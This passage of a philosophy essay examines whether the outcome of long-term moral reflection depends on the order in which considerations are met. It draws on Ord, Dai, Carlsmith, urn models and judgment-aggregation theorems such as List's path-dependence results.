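Ord admits that eliminating every trap before reflecting is a simplification, but he thinks it is roughly right to deal with traps first. He compares this to putting out the current fires and building good defenses against new ones before sitting down to think. He expects any later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also opposes giving the long reflection a formal structure, which is one reason he worries less that a bad start would ruin it. Moral thought has advanced for 3,000 years without anyone in charge, and he would let it continue.

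That answers part of the objection, because a society without an official plan has fewer rules that could become permanent. But the order of considerations matters just as much. Even if nobody plans the curriculum, people will learn some things before others, depending on which books happened to survive and which countries were rich.

Dai thinks people are too flawed to secure their future first and reflect afterwards. They are bad at philosophy without realizing how bad, they are easy to manipulate, and much of their morality is a competition for status. They might end the reflection early out of overconfidence, or get stuck in a basin of attraction that leads to the wrong outcome. He believes humanity can be secure only after largely correcting these flaws. He prefers the name "long self-correction" because "reflection" suggests that people only need more time to think. Ord agrees about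 many of the flaws and regards self-correction as part of the long reflection, though he isn't sure that "humans are bad at philosophy" is even a meaningful claim.

The two therefore agree that humanity should slow down but disagree about whether safety or wisdom has to come first. If Dai is right, protecting people as they are now could preserve their flaws along with their options. *Reminder*, a post arguing that morality is still an unsolved problem, questions a related assumption made by many AI alignment researchers, that the person they are helping is unsure of their values and eager to examine them. Such a person might need only safety, resources and time, but someone who has never doubted their values could spend 10,000 years in safety without examining them.

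Dai says that the conclusion someone reaches through reflection could be wrong by the standard of true normativity or of competent reflection. An idealizing subjectivist can use only the second standard. If competent reflection leads to different conclusions depending on the order of considerations, the subjectivist cannot call one of them a trap merely because other people reached another.

### Whether protected societies would converge

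MacAskill hopes that, if there is a correct moral view, well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. He also hopes to find a goal that people with different values could all support. Stocker doubts both. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argues that some genuine goods exclude one another. Athens valued broad political participation and Sparta valued discipline, and no city could have had as much participation as Athens and as much discipline as Sparta. The classical and Christian traditions have influenced each other for two thousand years without merging into a single view of how to live. All traditions may share only something like the Golden Rule, which Stocker considers too basic to organize a society.

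Two thousand years without agreement is some evidence against convergence, but for most of that time people were reflecting in conditions far from a protected environment. Ord finds history more encouraging, because people have made moral progress over thousands of years, often in terrible conditions and with very few of them free to think about such questions. He expects that they would get there if they avoided the traps and had long enough. A skeptical reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* replied that much of this progress came from changed circumstances. For example, machines made it cheaper to do without slaves, and cameras made it riskier to behave badly in public.

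Even if the progress is real, it mostly comes from one history, in which humanity went through its considerations in one order. The people who call the result progress hold the values that order led to. We would need at least one other history to learn whether a different order would have led to different values.

A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how the balance of opinion in a society can stabilize at a level that depends on chance. The society starts with one person at X and one at Y, and each newcomer adopts the view of one earlier member, chosen at random from everyone who has ever taken part. If the first newcomer copies X, the next has two chances in three of doing the same. By the time 100 people have taken part, every number of X supporters from 1 to 99 is equally likely. As more people join, the share at X changes less and less, but where it settles depends largely on the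 first few newcomers. One such society might stabilize with 90% of its people at X, and another with 20%.

The outcome is different if some newcomers think for themselves. Suppose one in ten ignores the others, weighs the arguments alone, and chooses Y with a probability of 70%. Every such society will eventually approach 70% at Y, whatever its first members thought. This supports Ord's optimism, because even a little independent thought is enough if people wait, but the wait may be very long. The average distance from 70% halves only when the number of people who have ever taken part grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If half of the newcomers think for themselves, a factor of 4 is enough.

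The result also assumes that independent thinkers choose Y equally often in every society. But people who think independently of their neighbors can still be influenced by the curriculum. If schools in one country teach A first and schools in another teach B first, then with the usual bonus all the independent thinkers in the first country choose X, and all those in the second choose Y. The two countries then move steadily toward opposite views, and they move faster the more independent their citizens are.

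Free movement and a shared conversation between the countries would probably produce more agreement than isolation. But if newcomers in the model copy people from both countries, the two become one larger society, and its final view can still depend on who joined first. Another reader in the discussion suggested that moral progress comes from ideas spreading through a large network of people with different blind spots, who correct one another, but worried that a few AI systems with very similar opinions could come to dominate such a network.

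To find out whether the order in which it considered things had shaped its values, a civilization would have to keep some of its societies apart, teach them the same things in different orders, and let them meet only after their views had settled. The people in each society would have to go hundreds of generations without books, arguments or friends from the others.

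## Whether the choice of a remedy can itself be neutral

A civilization that found such differences between its societies would still have to choose a remedy. Different remedies lead to different results even in the running example, where A gives X 3 points, B gives Y 4 points, and the view a person already holds gets a bonus of 2.

| Remedy | What happens to the bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the reflection in many orders | It helps X in half the runs and Y in the other half | X and Y get half the runs each |
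| Reset the thinker before each consideration | It never applies | Y, by 4 to 3 |
| Present A and B together | It never applies | Y, by 4 to 3 |
| Withhold conviction until the end | It never applies | Y, by 4 to 3 |
| Reflect in a protected environment | It helps whichever view comes first | X if A comes first, Y if B does |

Sampling many orders gives each view the same chance to benefit from attachment, while resetting lets neither view benefit. Both remedies are even-handed, so a designer can't choose between them on fairness alone and has to decide whether attachment should count.

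If attachment is a distortion, the answer is Y. If attachment matters, but nobody has a reason to prefer the attachments that one order produces, an even split is more appropriate. Someone could also hold that only the attachments a person has actually formed should count, which is how most people think about their own families. In that case, a person who met A first in life should stay with X.

The choice of remedy doesn't always matter. If B had a strength of 6, every row of the table would end at Y.

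### Combining the remedies

Using several remedies together does not necessarily avoid the choice between them, because one remedy can settle the result by itself. Suppose a designer runs the reflection 738 times in random orders and has the thinker withhold conviction in every run. Withholding conviction makes every run end at Y, so one run would have been enough.

The designer could instead let 738 ordinary runs finish, and then show all the endpoints to a thinker who forms no conviction until she has seen every one. She finds about 369 runs at X and 369 at Y, which gives her no reason to prefer either. She could weigh A and B themselves, and would then choose Y, but she could have done that without the runs. The result therefore depends on which of the two remedies the designer applies first.

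Giving the remedies equal weight doesn't help either, because the result depends on how the designer counts them, just as it did with considerations. The protected environment changes nothing by itself, so it can be left out. Of the other four remedies, three favor Y (resetting, joint presentation and withheld conviction) and one is evenly split, which gives Y 87.5% of the weight. But those three all work by removing attachment, and if the designer counts them as one remedy, Y's share falls to 75%.

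### Three ways to justify a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify a procedure for idealizing someone. It might be the right one whatever the person thinks of it, the one the person actually favors, or the one the person would favor after idealization.

His best candidate for a procedure that is right in itself is to give the person full information. If no independent facts about value exist, someone with full information has nothing left to discover that could correct them. But the person hears both A and B in every procedure in the table. Since all the procedures provide full information, it gives us no reason to choose one over another.

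Carlsmith also doubts that full information is the right standard for everyone. He imagines a man with little interest in the truth, who would use any opportunity to deceive himself and stop inquiring. It isn't obvious why this man's values should depend on a version of him who was made to learn everything.

A designer could require calm, empathy or a vivid imagination as well as information. Carlsmith asks why the person should reflect in a cool hour instead of a hot one. In the example, a cool hour might reduce the bonus for attachment from 2 to less than 1, and then Y would win in either order. A designer who required calm would have taken a side on attachment without saying so.

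Asking what the person actually favors fits the spirit of subjectivism better. If she trusts her judgment most when she has withheld conviction, then her idealized self should reflect that way. But she may have no settled opinion about procedures. Suppose she finds two arguments plausible. One, with a strength of 3, is that a view shouldn't gain weight from having come first, which supports resetting. The other, with a strength of 4, is that people may stand by what they have lived by, which supports counting attachment. If she hears the argument for resetting first and becomes attached to it, its strength rises to 5 and resetting wins. If she hears the other argument first, counting attachment wins. Her choice of a remedy for order dependence would then itself depend on order.

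Carlsmith describes a similar case. Bob has to set up a parliament of different versions of himself, and the kind he chooses depends on the weather, his breakfast, and which books he read in what order. Someone could ask Bob which of these choices best represents his real plan for working out his values, but his answer might also vary with the weather and the books.

Even a person with a firm opinion about procedures might not want it to overrule everything else. Suppose Harriet wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but both attitudes are desires, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should have more authority. Similarly, suppose a woman favors resetting and then learns that it would make her give up X, which she cherishes. She could give up X, or she could treat the loss as evidence that resetting is a bad procedure for her. She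 can't do the latter if her present opinion of procedures is beyond criticism, although people often revise their methods for such reasons.

### Procedures that approve of themselves

A subjectivist could allow for mistakes about procedures by appealing to what the person would favor after idealization. But someone has to choose that idealization, which raises the same question again. To avoid this circle, the subjectivist could require a procedure to be self-ratifying, meaning that a person who went through it would then choose it.

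This is too easy to satisfy. A woman who hears A first ends at X, and she can approve of hearing A first because it leads people to X. If she hears B first, she ends at Y and can approve of that order because it leads people to Y. She can also approve of resetting, which leads to Y. Carlsmith adds that someone able to brainwash him into wanting only paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as an awakening.

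Sampling many orders does worse on this test than brainwashing. Suppose the woman judges procedures only by their results. At X, she would rather have heard A first than have X receive only half the runs. At Y, she would rather have heard B first or used resetting. She would not choose sampling at either endpoint, so the test rejects a procedure that gives both views an equal chance, even though it accepts procedures that favor one view completely.

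A more demanding approach is to check every step of the reflection for mistakes. But each check also consists of steps, which could themselves be mistaken. If checking one step takes ten more, checking those takes a hundred, and after six levels there are a million unchecked steps. Carlsmith imagines an army of copies of himself, none of whom can move until their supervisors arrive, while the supervisors wait for their own supervisors.

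An idealizing subjectivist has no independent truth to measure error against, so they can't justify stopping by saying that any remaining error is too small to matter. Stopping after six levels instead of seven may be sensible, but it means accepting the sixth level's results without checking them.

### Putting premises before conclusions

A designer who can't find a neutral procedure could choose an order, announce it and defend it. One natural choice is to consider premises before conclusions, since a conclusion is supposed to rest on its premises. Researchers in judgment aggregation, who study how groups can combine yes-or-no judgments on connected questions, have worked out what such a rule does. Their results also apply to one person who reflects in many orders, because each of her runs, like a committee member, has a consistent set of views.

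The standard example is a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the judges vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) quote the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager as saying of such cases that "we have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed".

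List (2004), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, examines what happens when a group decides such questions one at a time and lets earlier decisions constrain later ones. Gold and List applied the same model to individuals, whose verdicts vary with the order only if their starting dispositions conflict. A group's verdicts can vary with the order even when every member is consistent.

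In a working paper with the same title, List (2002) describes a government with three members. Each wants to raise spending on a different two of education, health care and defense, so every increase has a majority. All three members oppose higher taxes, but they agree that raising spending in all three areas would require higher taxes.

If the government decides on taxes first, it rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education and health care, and has to refuse more for defense, although two of the three members want it. If it decides on spending first, it approves all three spending increases and then has to raise taxes, which every member opposes.

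Deciding about spending first means settling the premises before the conclusion. A person who combined her runs by this rule could therefore adopt a conclusion that she had rejected in every run, which is a serious drawback even though the rule sounds reasonable.

The rule does have advantages. The group never accepts a claim that contradicts its earlier decisions, and once everyone has agreed on the order, nobody can change the result by rearranging the agenda. According to *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), the premise-based procedure can guarantee a consistent answer to every question, but it violates the standard conditions of neutrality and independence. Neutrality in this field means treating all propositions alike, and independence requires the group's verdict on a proposition to depend only on what its members think about that proposition.

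### What it would take to make the order irrelevant

List proved that a designer cannot find a voting rule that gives the same result in every order if members may hold any complete and consistent views, every member counts equally, and the group must reach a verdict on every proposition. Under any rule that turns the votes on each proposition into a verdict, some combinations of views will make the result depend on the order.

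List considers what happens if a group gives up one of these conditions, for example by letting a single member decide everything. For a person combining her runs, this would mean choosing one run and ignoring the others, so she would again have to decide which order that run should follow.

The group could also leave some questions open by requiring more than a simple majority. With m separate questions, it avoids contradictory results in different orders by accepting a claim only when more than (m − 1)/m of its members do. That means more than two-thirds for three questions, more than 90% for ten, and more than 99% for a hundred. In the court's case, exactly two-thirds of the judges accept each premise and exactly two-thirds reject liability, so the court would decide nothing. Even under this rule, one order can settle a question that another leaves open. Requiring unanimity removes that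 difference too, but leaves even more questions undecided.

The most hopeful possibility is that some combinations of views never arise. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If their number is odd, the majority always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent, so the order of the questions makes no difference. A person's runs might line up this way if they differed only in, say, how much weight she ended up giving to animals. She could find this out by checking the endpoints, without deciding whether attachment counts. But nothing guarantees that the runs will line up, and the donor's three endpoints can't, because their majority preferences form a cycle.

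### Where the order comes from

If the views don't line up, the designer needs an order and a reason for it. "Premises before conclusions" doesn't always pick one out. List imagines someone who is inclined to accept these four claims:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime by young people.
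- If it reduces crime by young people, it is justifiable.

Suppose he considers all four claims before the conclusion, as the rule requires, and never revises an earlier decision. If he takes them in this order, the first two commit him to rejecting national service, so when he then accepts that it reduces crime, he has to deny that this would justify it. If he begins with the two claims about crime, which the rule also allows, he ends up in favor of national service.

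The rule helps even less in the example with A and B, because neither consideration is a premise of the other. Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, extends List's approach to such cases. Some propositions still have priority over others, but unrelated ones can be left unranked instead of being placed in a single order. Dietrich gives conditions under which this produces consistent results, but also proves that weakening independence in this way does not always escape the impossibility theorems. Leaving A and B unranked accurately describes how they are related, but doesn't determine which to consider first.

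Other work also takes the order as given. Peleg and Zamir (2017), in *Sequential Aggregation of Judgments*, present a procedure that uses majority rule as much as possible, and they assume that the order of the issues is set outside the procedure. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) adopts their procedure as a more principled alternative to dictatorship, again with a fixed order that the theory doesn't supply. A designer can use these results to see what follows from an order, but must find the reasons for choosing it elsewhere.

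List suggests what such a reason might look like. An order can be a sequence in time or a ranking of propositions by weight. Letting earlier decisions bind later ones is most plausible when the two orders coincide, so that people decide the weightier questions first. A rule of hearing the stronger consideration first would at least be based on weight, but it still wouldn't explain the benefit of attachment.

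A fixed order also allows one kind of manipulation. Suppose the government has agreed to decide about taxes first, then education, health care and defense. The member who wants more money for health care and defense cares most about defense. If she votes honestly, health care passes and defense fails, but if she votes against health care, defense passes. Something similar can happen in one person's reflection without any deliberate lie. Someone who enjoys eating fish may see where the argument is going and become unusually skeptical of the evidence that fish feel pain. Judging the evidence before knowing what it will support would help, but only if the person could avoid guessing what that is.

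### Better without being neutral

Even if we cannot find a neutral procedure, some procedures can still be better than others. One reader of Carlsmith's essay imagined trying to solve a difficult philosophical problem while cold, tired and distracted. The sensible first steps are to get warm and rest, and someone with more money might also organize a conference. To justify turning on the heating, they need a reason to expect that they will think better in a warm room, but they don't need to prove that warmth is neutral between philosophical views.

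A strong reply to the regress is that a person choosing how to reflect can compare the available procedures, adopt the best, and use it to look for a better one. She doesn't need a procedure that no further check could improve. Carlsmith accepts that people can reasonably defer to a process that is better than their present judgment. He objects to the further claim that the output of some process makes things valuable, because that claim requires a particular process and a stopping point.

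Openness also makes a procedure easier to improve. If people don't know that a program sorts considerations alphabetically, and so always produces X, they can't object to the sorting. Once the rule is public, critics can ask whether its supporters would keep it if the two considerations swapped names. Supporters of X would have no reason to, because the rule would then produce Y. A person who believes in judging premises before conclusions could pass this test, since her reason doesn't depend on which conclusion wins. Critics could still show her the government that raises taxes against everyone's wishes, and she might add an exception for conclusions that every run rejects.

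List notes that when different orders lead to different results, justifying the chosen order becomes crucial to legitimacy. People can disagree about the proper order without casting doubt on the result if every order leads to the same one.

The person still has only her own values for judging which remedy is better. Someone who prizes loyalty may rank resetting last, while someone who prizes impartiality may rank it first, and both can give their reasons. Criticism can expose a rule that nobody would defend, such as alphabetical order, but it may not settle this disagreement.

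Carlsmith treats part of the answer as a choice. A friend was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it. No fact about what the friend would become could force him to accept its authority.

Letting a person reject any result of reflection removes the need for a neutral procedure, but it weakens one of the original attractions of idealization, which was to provide a standard by which her present values could be mistaken. She can always reject a result that implies she is wrong. She regains some of that standard if she openly adopts an order for her considerations. For example, if she says she will judge the evidence about fish before deciding what to eat, and then dismisses the evidence because she likes eating fish, she has made a mistake by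 her own rule.
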